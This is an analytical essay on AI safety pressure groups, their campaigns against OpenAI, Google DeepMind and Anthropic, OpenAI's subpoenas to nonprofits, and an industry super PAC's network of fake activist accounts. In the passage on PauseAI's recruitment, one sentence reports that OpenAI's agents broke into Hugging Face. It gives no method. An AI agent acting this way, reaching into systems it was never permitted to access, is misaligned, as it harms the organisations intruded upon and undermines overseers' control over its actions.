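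These answers come from what OpenAI had told California, the terms that the two attorneys general accepted, and a new agreement with Microsoft, not from a reply to the signatories. *OpenAI Sparks Trust Crisis*, an anonymous forum post from around the time of the letter, said OpenAI had not responded publicly, and it does not seem to have replied since. OpenAI's lawyers did contact Johnston. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a man came to his door with legal documents on 19 August, 15 days after the letter appeared.

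The unpublished operating agreement would help outsiders judge the answer on profit caps. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit was due to receive whatever remained after investors reached their caps. It now has a 26% stake, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. Whether the stake is better than the old arrangement depends on how much the caps added up to.

Suppose they added up to $2 trillion, an invented figure, and ignore the shares of employees. If OpenAI eventually produced $1 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the caps but gets $260 billion from its stake. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have got $8 trillion under the caps and gets only $2.6 trillion now. The two arrangements are equal when

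total − $2 trillion = 0.26 × total

which gives a total of about $2.7 trillion. Below that, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit. Above it, the old one was, and that is the case the caps were for, since their purpose was to share the proceeds if AI came to do most human work. The anonymous post adds that the signatories objected to a 20% annual rise in the cap from 2025. If the total rose at that rate, the invented $2 trillion would become about $4.1 trillion after four years, and the break-even point would move to $5.6 trillion. Nobody outside can do this calculation with real numbers unless OpenAI publishes them.

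### How this differs from asking for cage-free eggs

The letter to OpenAI formally requested information, though most signatories presumably cared more about what the answers would be. OpenAI could have answered all seven questions and still disappointed everyone who signed. It gave a complete answer about the profit caps, saying that it would remove them. A restaurant chain that agrees to a cage-free request, by contrast, has done what the campaigners wanted.

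Asking for information still made some sense. In 2023 Johnston had found that campaigners could not yet say exactly which safety practices to demand. Two years later, on the Future of Life Institute podcast, he discussed why transparency matters so much while technical solutions to AI safety are still hard to find. Campaigners can ask a company to publish a contract even if they don't know how to make its models safe. The request is also precise, because the contract is either public or not.

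The harder demand, to keep the caps, was far beyond what a consumer campaign can win. The Files said that OpenAI had $60 billion in venture funding and that investors had made their money conditional on changes such as unlimited returns. If all 10,000 signatories had been paying $20 a month for ChatGPT and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $2.4 million a year, or 0.004% of that funding. The signatories' reputations gave them more influence than their subscriptions did, but it is hard to see how that could have made up the difference.

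Critics also couldn't play OpenAI off against a competitor, as egg campaigners do with supermarkets, because no competitor shared its arrangement. OpenAI was restructuring only once, and the deal would be very hard to undo. Its critics also made incompatible demands. The Midas Project and its partners wanted the nonprofit to keep real power over the business. Public Citizen thought the business already ran the nonprofit in practice, so it urged that, if the deal went ahead, the money should go to a new, independent charity.

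The closest parallel in food is the caterers Johnston described, who fear losing a university's contract more than they fear students. The attorneys general were in the university's position. They could obstruct a deal worth far more to OpenAI than any group of customers, and they got detailed answers to their questions. A public letter could still help by giving the attorneys general questions to ask or making it politically easier for them to be strict, which is roughly what Johnston had hoped his letter-writing tool would do.

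### Adverts and videos

Unlike Control AI, which has run an advertising campaign, The Midas Project has no public record of buying adverts. When Johnston told donors in 2024 how he would spend extra money, he listed a co-founder, a campaigner and paid help with the group's websites, in that order. The group may have paid for small promotions, such as boosted social media posts, which rarely leave a trace outside the platforms' archives.

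It has put money into YouTube instead. Leighton Woodhouse's first video for the group, made in 2026, is about people who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Woodhouse asked his newsletter's readers to watch it on YouTube because early views might lead the site's algorithm to recommend it. He also invited questions about AI risk for future pieces and warned that his answers might be bleak.

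In his announcement, he asks people to watch the video but names no target and makes no demand. Videos like this are further from a corporate campaign than anything else the group has done. They might still help with a problem Johnston identified at the start, that people who worry about AI are seldom reminded of it. They may not work on every viewer. One of the first commenters on the announcement attributed the talk of killer machines to AI companies' need for hype before they sell shares to the public.

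## How did groups that demand a pause press the same companies?

Control AI is one of several groups founded since 2023 that publicly press AI companies to stop building more powerful models. These groups see a frontier safety policy as a small step at best, and at worst as an excuse to carry on. Control AI ran adverts attacking such policies before The Midas Project began demanding them.

The best known of these groups is PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023. It wants a global pause on frontier AI development until someone knows how to do it safely. Johnston was a volunteer and board member there. Holly Elmore, who founded its American sister organisation, PauseAI US, had previously researched wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities.

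Most of the other founders came from other backgrounds. Andrea Miotti, who founded Control AI, had worked on AI policy. Guido Reichstadter co-founded Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, founded Stop The AI Race, which organises marches in San Francisco. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up the British group Pull the Plug with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

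| Group | Main ask | Target | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | A global pause on frontier development | Companies and lawmakers | Protests, open letters, emails to politicians |
| Control AI | In 2023, no official backing for companies' scaling policies | Mainly governments | Adverts, polls, draft laws |
| Stop AI | An immediate halt | OpenAI and Anthropic | Blockades, a hunger strike |
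| StakeOut.AI | Stricter laws | Lawmakers and the public | Petitions, webinars, victims' stories |
| Stop The AI Race | A promise from each company head to pause if the others do | Company heads, later governments | A hunger strike by its founder, marches |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Governments and companies | Marches, disrupting industry events |

StakeOut.AI did not last long. The researcher Peter Park and his co-founders wanted to tell the stories of people AI had already harmed, such as women depicted in deepfake pornography and artists whose work had been used to train the AI that replaced them. They held a webinar for Hollywood actors and graded proposals for governing AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark presented their scorecard at the first AI safety summit. But they never asked any company to make a specific change, so no company could have ended the pressure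 by agreeing to one.

### Control AI's adverts against scaling policies

Control AI formed in October 2023, weeks before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. AI companies were promoting frontier safety policies, which they then called responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company continues to build more powerful models as long as its safeguards keep up with the danger it finds.

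Control AI objected to the first half of that bargain. *Taking control* (2023), a paper from the same month, explains why some people see scaling itself as the danger: most AI research, such as work on detecting cancer, doesn't need ever larger general models, and the extreme risks come from the few companies trying to surpass human performance. On this view, a scaling policy accepts continued scaling before anyone has debated whether it should happen.

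The adverts used company leaders' own warnings of catastrophe to attack their safety policies. ControlAI says in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* that all the major companies pushed for these policies while admitting a 10–25% chance that AGI would wipe out humanity. Such figures are usually individual leaders' guesses, and they vary, so attributing one range to the whole industry is questionable. ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll in which 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

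The group says it made AI front-page news in Britain and kept any endorsement of scaling out of the summit's communiqué. It also says it reversed official support for scaling policies, so that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would not use the term even when asked. Another result it claims is a speech in which Sunak recognised AI as a major extinction risk.

The timing makes some of this hard to believe. Sunak gave a speech on the risks of AI on 26 October, the same month Control AI formed. If that is the speech Control AI means, his staff were probably planning it before the adverts could have had much effect. On 27 October, the UK Government recommended "responsible capability scaling" to AI companies, and the leading ones published their safety policies at its request. If officials abandoned the idea at Bletchley, they did so within a week of recommending it.

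They returned to it within seven months, when the same government co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments. Control AI may have made one phrase awkward for politicians to say, but the documents it opposed became standard in the industry. No company appears to have withdrawn one because of the adverts, though Control AI had not really asked companies to do so. It wanted governments to withhold their approval of the documents.

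Control AI has since focused mostly on governments. It campaigned against exempting general-purpose models from the EU's AI Act, then against deepfakes, drafting British and American bills to combat them, according to its *Campaign against Deepfakes*. Since March 2025 it has run the Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign to prevent superintelligence.

### PauseAI's campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind was much closer to an egg campaign. On 25 March, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use and published nothing about its safety tests. A Google product head said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow. By then, according to TIME, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

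*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) brought the gap to wider attention on 9 April. Google published a short model card a week later, 22 days after releasing the model. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific tests, in which the model showed significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. Google now mentioned outside testers but did not name them. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google had also declined to tell Fortune whether they included Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

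PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. It called this its biggest protest yet, although Transformer later put the crowd at a few dozen. The organisers asked Google to do three things, which they set out in PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025):

- define a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models
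- state, for each model, which government agencies and other outsiders test it, and exactly when

All three were about disclosure. PauseAI told its supporters that its ultimate goal was still a moratorium but that, for now, it wanted "basic accountability".

Volunteers then emailed their elected representatives. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, made the same three requests of Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty politicians had signed at publication, and the total later reached 63. Newspapers called them British lawmakers, which is accurate but may suggest more influence over national law than they had. Fourteen sat in the House of Commons, 22 in the House of Lords, and the other 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Still, they came from more than ten parties and included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

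In reply, a Google spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the company was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the AI Security Institute and others had tested its models. Google gave TIME the names of three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said the Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

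The campaign's clearest result was Google's disclosure about government testing. In April Google would not say whether the government had tested the model. In August it confirmed that the government had, and admitted that the test came late. The campaign shares the credit with a journalist, because TIME had the letter before publication and asked Google about the testing.

It is less clear whether Google broke its word. PauseAI thought Google had broken the spirit of paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, on assessing risks before deployment, and the letter of paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders are involved. Critics replied that the commitments set no date for publishing results, and that Meta and xAI had published less than Google. They also argued that much of the danger comes from models that companies use internally before launch, and that a launch-day deadline could make staff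 rush the tests. PauseAI's supporters answered that they were mainly worried about whether Google had done thorough testing before release at all.

Paragraph VIII may require an explanation for every model, as PauseAI assumed, or only a general account of how a company works with outsiders. Refusing to answer a direct question about the government's role is hard to reconcile with either reading.

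PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group targeted DeepMind because it was nearby, though he was concerned about other companies too. DeepMind also had a better reputation than Meta or xAI, so it had more to lose.

Google's reporting did improve later that year, but unevenly.

| What PauseAI asked for | What Google did afterwards |
|---|---|
| A definition of deployment that includes public previews | It does not seem to have published one |
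| A timeline for safety reports on all future models | It set no general timeline, but reported on Gemini 3 Pro in the month it launched |
| The names of outside testers and the dates of their tests | It named some testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, but gave almost no dates |

In May 2025, before the protest, Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it published one detailed technical report per model family, after general release. In November, it published a separate document on severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google also said that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contained more essential information than earlier cards.

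The newsletter writer Zvi still complained that the new report did not name the outside testers. About three weeks later, Google DeepMind (2025) named three testers of Gemini 3, the same firms it had named to TIME, in an announcement about working more closely with the AI Security Institute. The improvement did not last. According to Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google ran the tests its framework requires for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 but published only a quick summary. Google also released the upgraded Deep Think that month without publishing new evaluations.

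### The hunger strikes and the conditional pause

On 1 September 2025, three days after the letter, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he was taking vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and repair the harm they had done. Anthropic could not have met that demand without closing most of its business.

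A few days later, Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London with a much smaller request. He wanted Hassabis to say that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi said in Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) that if enough leaders said this publicly, it would lead to a coordinated pause. Neither company immediately commented.

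According to Stop The AI Race, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, the main request of the September protest. Amodei reportedly said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. It is unclear whether the hunger strike influenced either remark, since Hassabis spoke four months after it began and company leaders had discussed slowing down together before. Hassabis also had not made a commitment in the egg campaigners' sense, because he gave no terms or date and nobody could check whether he kept his word.

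Johnston's cost rule helps explain why a company head who would refuse an ordinary pause might promise to pause if all competitors do too. In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay cost an AI company $700 million, including $500 million for the risk that a competitor would take a lasting lead. If all competitors stop too, that risk disappears and the cost falls to $200 million. If the company thinks there is only a 1% chance that the others will ever stop, the promise has an expected cost of $2 million. Withstanding the campaign would cost $4 million, so the company makes the promise.

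A conditional promise to pause costs a company more as others join. Once every other company has made the promise and means it, the last one brings about the pause by agreeing, which costs it the full $200 million. Each egg pledge, by contrast, makes the next easier to win. An early promise to pause is therefore weak evidence that the campaign can win over every company. The last promise may also be easy to win if the company's leader believes the race may end in catastrophe and would welcome a joint pause.

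On 21 March 2026, supporters of Stop The AI Race marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The group wanted Musk, Altman and Amodei each to commit publicly to pausing if every other major company did, with independent auditors to check compliance (Stop The AI Race, 2026). *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of protesters. None of the three men seems to have made the commitment.

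The organisers argued that OpenAI had already partly committed to a pause, because its charter says it will stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI. That overstates the charter, which covers only a project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety. In their invitation to a second march, Stop The AI Race, they also accused Anthropic of "quietly" dropping its own promise to pause, but Anthropic had published that change in a new version of its policy.

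### From company offices to governments

Larger protests followed in 2026, with demands that no single company could grant. On 28 February, PauseAI (2026) and Pull the Plug led more than 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask company heads to support a pause. The marchers came for different reasons. Transformer met illustrators who feared for their livelihoods and people worried about data centres' water use, as well as the usual campaigners on extinction. A broad coalition draws more people, but it also makes it harder for a company to tell which change would end the protests.

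Hunter's *Photos* (2026) reported that hundreds gathered in July at the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September, the company heads began asking for government help in slowing down. Trazzi responded by organising a march from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall, to ask the mayor to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that the marchers also wanted a global treaty and called on employees to quit.

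KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that by October, protesters outside OpenAI were directing their message at Congress. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* reported that about 150 people returned on 14 November, ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, to ask for an American-Chinese treaty banning superintelligence. One of them, a former software engineer, said that pressing a single company no longer made sense to him because if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would get ahead, and if only America did, China would.

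This is the objection companies make, and it is a good reason to want a treaty. It also means that the offices were only a setting for the protest, because OpenAI could not have ended it by agreeing with the protesters. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, reported on a demonstration five days later. That one at least coincided with an event that mattered to the company, since new shareholders might care about bad publicity.

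Pull the Plug prefers to confront executives in person. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, its members interrupted a London dinner where a senior Nvidia executive was speaking, then posted the video. The group has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. The funder's anonymity invites the same suspicion that The Midas Project faced at its launch, and the suspicion is more justified here.

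### Do voluntary policies help or provide cover?

Pause advocates think a safety policy can do harm even if a company follows it, because development continues by default and stops only if the company's own tests find a danger. They also think it lets governments cite the policy instead of passing a law. Britain asked companies for their policies in 2023, and the PauseAI marchers complained in February 2026 that it had still not passed any AI legislation. Miller told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and that it was time for regulation.

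Later events support part of this. xAI broke its own limit within a week, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause, the promise a pause advocate would have valued most.

Incremental campaigners start with demands a company might accept, because a group that starts with a demand no company will accept never builds a reputation that makes other companies fear its campaigns. Voluntary policies can also lead to laws rather than replace them. California's SB 53, for example, turned the voluntary practice of publishing a safety framework into a legal duty. A pause advocate would reply that the law still lets companies keep developing AI.

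The disagreement is largely about time. If a hen leaves her cage in 2030 instead of 2025, the campaign has still helped her, so slow progress is worth having. But small steps on AI may achieve nothing if a company builds a system that nobody can control before they add up to a large one. Someone who expects such a system within a few years has reason to demand a pause even with poor odds, while someone who expects it to take decades has time to build up from small wins.

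In practice the two camps overlap. PauseAI's requests to Google were as modest as any of The Midas Project's demands, and they drew more of a response than PauseAI's calls for a moratorium. But The Midas Project can offer to stop campaigning after a company makes a concession, while PauseAI has said in advance that it won't be satisfied until development pauses.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

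A reader had cited the radical flank effect in defence of Control AI's adverts, and it also appears in Harris's 2023 post. If the effect is real, PauseAI could make The Midas Project more effective even if no company ever pauses.

Some experiments suggest that radical groups may help their moderate allies while harming their own reputation. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported online experiments in which people read about moderate and radical factions of animal-rights and climate movements. Radical tactics made the moderate faction look more reasonable by comparison and increased support for it. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. Willer and Feinberg had also found, with Chloe Kovacheff, that extreme protests make people less sympathetic to the movement that carries them out.

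In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston observed that the pause groups made radical demands but did not use radical tactics, and that their protests were less confrontational than many Humane League campaigns. If the experiments carry over to AI, polite marches for a moratorium would do little to help moderates, while blockades and hunger strikes might do more. Three years later, in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) still found a gap between the movement's sense of urgency and its willingness to take drastic measures.

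History is an unreliable guide to whether radicals will succeed. Johnston thinks they played a large part in ending slavery and winning votes for women, and that people who compare ways of doing good underrate radicals. But he called the idea that radicals with the right cause eventually win a "very convenient theory", because hateful movements have succeeded too.

Nobody appears to have measured whether pressure from pause groups makes AI executives more willing to deal with moderates. Growth in the groups' membership doesn't answer that question, because much of it seems to come from news about AI. According to Formosa Deportiva, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and reached 681 in the week that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit with a warning that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI also held protests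 in three cities that week, its best for recruitment, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from its tactics and how much from the news.

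## How did OpenAI and the industry's political groups respond to critics?

Most of the companies that these groups pressed either ignored them or replied through a spokesperson. Two weeks after the open letter about its restructuring, OpenAI also had its lawyers demand The Midas Project's documents as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. About a week later, news broke that OpenAI's president was backing a new political fund to resist AI regulation. The Midas Project has since investigated that fund's network.

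### What OpenAI demanded

On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with legal documents. He worked for Smoking Gun Investigations, a local firm that OpenAI had hired. Johnston was travelling in California and learned of the visit from his roommate by text. He eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for his organisation, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

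A subpoena is a legal order to provide evidence. In an American federal lawsuit, lawyers for either side can send one to people who have no part in the case, without a judge's approval. These third-party subpoenas exist because outsiders sometimes hold evidence that neither side has. For example, if Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI, the campaigners' records might show it.

OpenAI wanted to know who had funded The Midas Project, when, and how much each donor gave. It also wanted every document and message about OpenAI's governance, its structure and any possible change to either. Johnston said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Landymore reported that Johnston later told an interviewer it covered potential investors too. Some of this material was sensitive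 because the group had spoken in confidence to former OpenAI employees while preparing the OpenAI Files, and it held private information about people who had signed the open letter.

At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas in the case, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The others included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that makes grants. The Tech Oversight Project, The Midas Project's partner on the OpenAI Files, had not reported receiving a subpoena by late October.

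### What a recipient can do

Someone who gets a subpoena for documents can hand them over, negotiate for a narrower request, object in writing, or ask a judge to cancel ("quash") the subpoena. A recipient who objects in writing can usually withhold the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order.

Dealing with a subpoena is expensive for a small organisation. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said the recipients would have to search their records extensively and pay lawyers, and that trying to quash the subpoenas would cost just as much. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought saved the three-person group thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a legal bill of $30,000, for example, would have used up more than 40% of a year's income.

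A company can use a subpoena more easily than the defamation suits Johnston had warned about, because the company doesn't have to accuse the recipient of wrongdoing. Johnston found a lawyer, talked to other recipients and learned that he didn't have to hand over everything requested.

### OpenAI's reasons

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X in October, after Calvin described how a sheriff's deputy interrupted his dinner to deliver one. Zvi is very hostile to OpenAI's conduct, but his *OpenAI #15* quotes both of Kwon's statements at length.

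Kwon said that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, which Kwon found odd for a safety group, and he believed it had done so without fully disclosing its funding. He said OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called a subpoena a routine way to gather facts, and said a group without relevant information could reply that it had none. He also said that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that OpenAI's law firm had told the company someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

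In his second statement, Kwon said that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued. He thought this raised the same questions about funding and coordination. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the critics kept avoiding the question of who was really paying them, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI had some basis for asking. It had brought counterclaims against Musk for harassing the company, and Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee, accepts that this gave it a right to relevant evidence from outsiders. But he thinks the requests had to be narrow and well founded, and that these were neither. (Page had worked with several of the groups on *Not for Private Gain*, so he was not a neutral observer.)

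The grounds for suspecting The Midas Project in particular were weak. Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if anyone had asked. The group had publicly said that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked saintly in comparison. Johnston had discussed the idea for such a group on a public forum in August 2023, months before Musk first sued OpenAI. But a denial might not have spared him the subpoena. The San Francisco Foundation says it told OpenAI's representatives in a meeting that it had no relationship with Musk, and was subpoenaed anyway.

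Kwon published the nine requests to Encode and invited people to judge what they were about.

| What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to Musk and his suspected allies? |
|---|---|
| Documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode | Yes |
| Documents on involvement by Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in its advocacy, and its messages with them (two requests) | Yes |
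| Documents on gifts or investments from Musk | Yes |
| The names of all its funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| All documents on OpenAI's governance and structure | No |
| All documents on SB 53 | No. Musk's involvement is only one of the things included |
| Documents on Musk's involvement in the August open letter | Yes |
| Documents on the February 2025 bid for OpenAI | Mostly. It also covers any other bid |

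Six of the nine requests fit Kwon's explanation fairly well. A full list of funders might also have exposed someone passing on Musk's money. Encode's messages about SB 53 seem much less likely to reveal anything about Musk that the narrower requests would not. Encode was campaigning for the bill at the time, and Calvin says OpenAI was lobbying to weaken it. But Kwon said OpenAI had only commented on the bill and never opposed it.

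Kwon responded to the complaint about breadth by saying that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. Calvin says Encode sent a written objection that OpenAI never answered, while Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil and professional exchanges. Both accounts could be true, but there is no sign that OpenAI offered to narrow the request. The subpoena to Johnston made the same sweeping requests about funders and governance but did not mention SB 53.

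Page pointed out that the recipients had all campaigned against the restructuring. They included Encode and three groups that had filed nothing in the Musk case: The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general decided whether to approve the deal.

The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this, but he thought OpenAI might just have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would explain why the requests were so broad, but not why Kwon defended them after the public outcry. By contrast, OpenAI quickly backed down in 2024 when its threats to take equity from departing employees became public. Nobody has produced a document showing what OpenAI intended with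 the subpoenas, so the case that it overreached is stronger than the case that it set out to intimidate.

### How the matter ended

The judge supervising the exchange of evidence in the Musk case grew impatient with OpenAI. The court had let the company look into Musk's attempt to buy it, but said in August that it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August the judge blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg. Those subjects could come up again later in the case.

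The ruling overlapped with some of the requests to nonprofits, but the judge did not decide the nonprofits' own objections. No court seems to have ruled on the subpoena to The Midas Project.

In October, Kwon said that the period for gathering evidence had closed, "and that's that". Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the documents and refused to provide others, and most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, according to Kwon. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI wanted, and he does not appear to have said publicly what, if anything, he produced. The demand seems to have lapsed without a formal end, and OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk funded the group.

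OpenAI continued to accuse Musk himself. In April 2026, weeks before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

### Insurance and publicity

The Midas Project's clearest loss was access to insurance. After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy insurance for legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Johnston argued that making a group uninsurable is another way to limit what it says.

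He described applying for insurance only after the subpoena, so it isn't certain that he could have bought it earlier. A tiny nonprofit that accuses rich companies of breaking their promises is probably an unattractive customer for insurers anyway. But one insurer cited the dispute, which gives his claim some support. The effect could also last longer than the subpoena did, because a group that cannot get insurance has to think harder about each accusation it publishes.

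The subpoenas also brought OpenAI bad publicity, some of it from its own staff. Joshua Achiam, who led the company's mission alignment team, wrote on X that he might be risking his whole career by speaking out. He said OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Johnston had feared that his campaigns would alienate employees like Achiam, but the subpoenas gave Achiam a reason to defend OpenAI's critics.

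Johnston got more press attention than any of his campaigns had brought him. He spoke to The Verge and the media organisation More Perfect Union, and appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. There is no public evidence that the attention brought in donations. The Verge described Johnston as the group's only employee in October 2025, and Woodhouse joined the next year. Neither he nor the group has said that the subpoena had anything to do with it.

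Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that people were reading about subpoenas instead of OpenAI's restructuring, which she considered the real issue. The Verge's article appeared on 20 October, and the company completed the restructuring eight days later.

Johnston said the tactic had not worked on him but might have if he had been less experienced or more easily intimidated. Any critics who fell silent would have little reason to announce it, so nobody can tell from the groups that spoke up how many others were deterred. The same is true of potential sources, since a former employee who reads that OpenAI has demanded a watchdog's private messages may decide not to contact the group.

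### Leading the Future

The fund that launched that August, Leading the Future, is a super PAC. This kind of American political committee may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it reports its donors and doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the fund would put $100 million behind AI-friendly politicians in both main parties. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

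By April 2026, the fund and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The fund itself raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Earlier, Brockman and his wife had given $25 million of the fund's $75 million, according to the Tech Oversight Project.

OpenAI has tried to distance itself from the fund and says it has no control over it. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out that Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, had named OpenAI among its corporate funders. Unlike a super PAC, a nonprofit of this kind can keep its donors secret.

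### Influencers who agreed with each other

The Midas Project began investigating political influence in January 2026, starting with campaigns it has not connected to Leading the Future. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) described similar posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a federal bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. More than a dozen conservative influencers had posted them within 27 hours, and two had made the same typo.

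The following month, five conservative accounts published seven posts attacking a Florida bill to regulate large data centres. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* compared their wording and found that all seven warned of higher taxes, energy bills or other costs, and six claimed the bill would destroy jobs. The posts stopped the night before a committee approved the bill by 24 votes to 1.

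Johnston suspected Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post. He had found that one participant in the January campaign was a recruiter for the firm. His evidence for Florida was thinner. Four of the five accounts had promoted the film *Sound of Freedom* in 2023, when Influenceable was running a campaign for it, but they could have done so without being paid.

The similarities are good evidence that somebody shared talking points with the influencers, but they don't show that anyone paid them. Johnston acknowledged that he had no conclusive proof, since the same influencers might work for several firms or join in for free. He named the chipmaker Nvidia as a likely suspect because it had opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act and sells chips for data centres, but those facts show only that it had a motive.

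### The anonymous accounts

The evidence against Leading the Future's own network is stronger, because the network admitted part of it. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED in May that Build American AI had used outside firms to court left-of-centre influencers. In June, Lorenz and The Midas Project exposed several anonymous X accounts linked to the network.

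At least one of the accounts posed as an opponent of AI. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, described a post with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". The account also compared Altman to a caterpillar that kills insects and wears their body parts, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling. Anyone who believed the account belonged to a real activist would have found the movement frightening, which would help an industry that wants to discredit its critics.

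The rifle post appeared two weeks before an attack on Altman, but there is no public evidence that the attacker saw it.

Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several of the accounts, conceding that they were fake and placing the responsibility on the vendor. It is still unclear whether anyone at Build American AI or Leading the Future approved the posts. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* goes further than the admission, because a group can pay a vendor that runs fake accounts without ordering it to call for violence.

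The admission was awkward for OpenAI because the company had said days earlier, in standards for political advocacy on AI published on 1 June, that groups should not use astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

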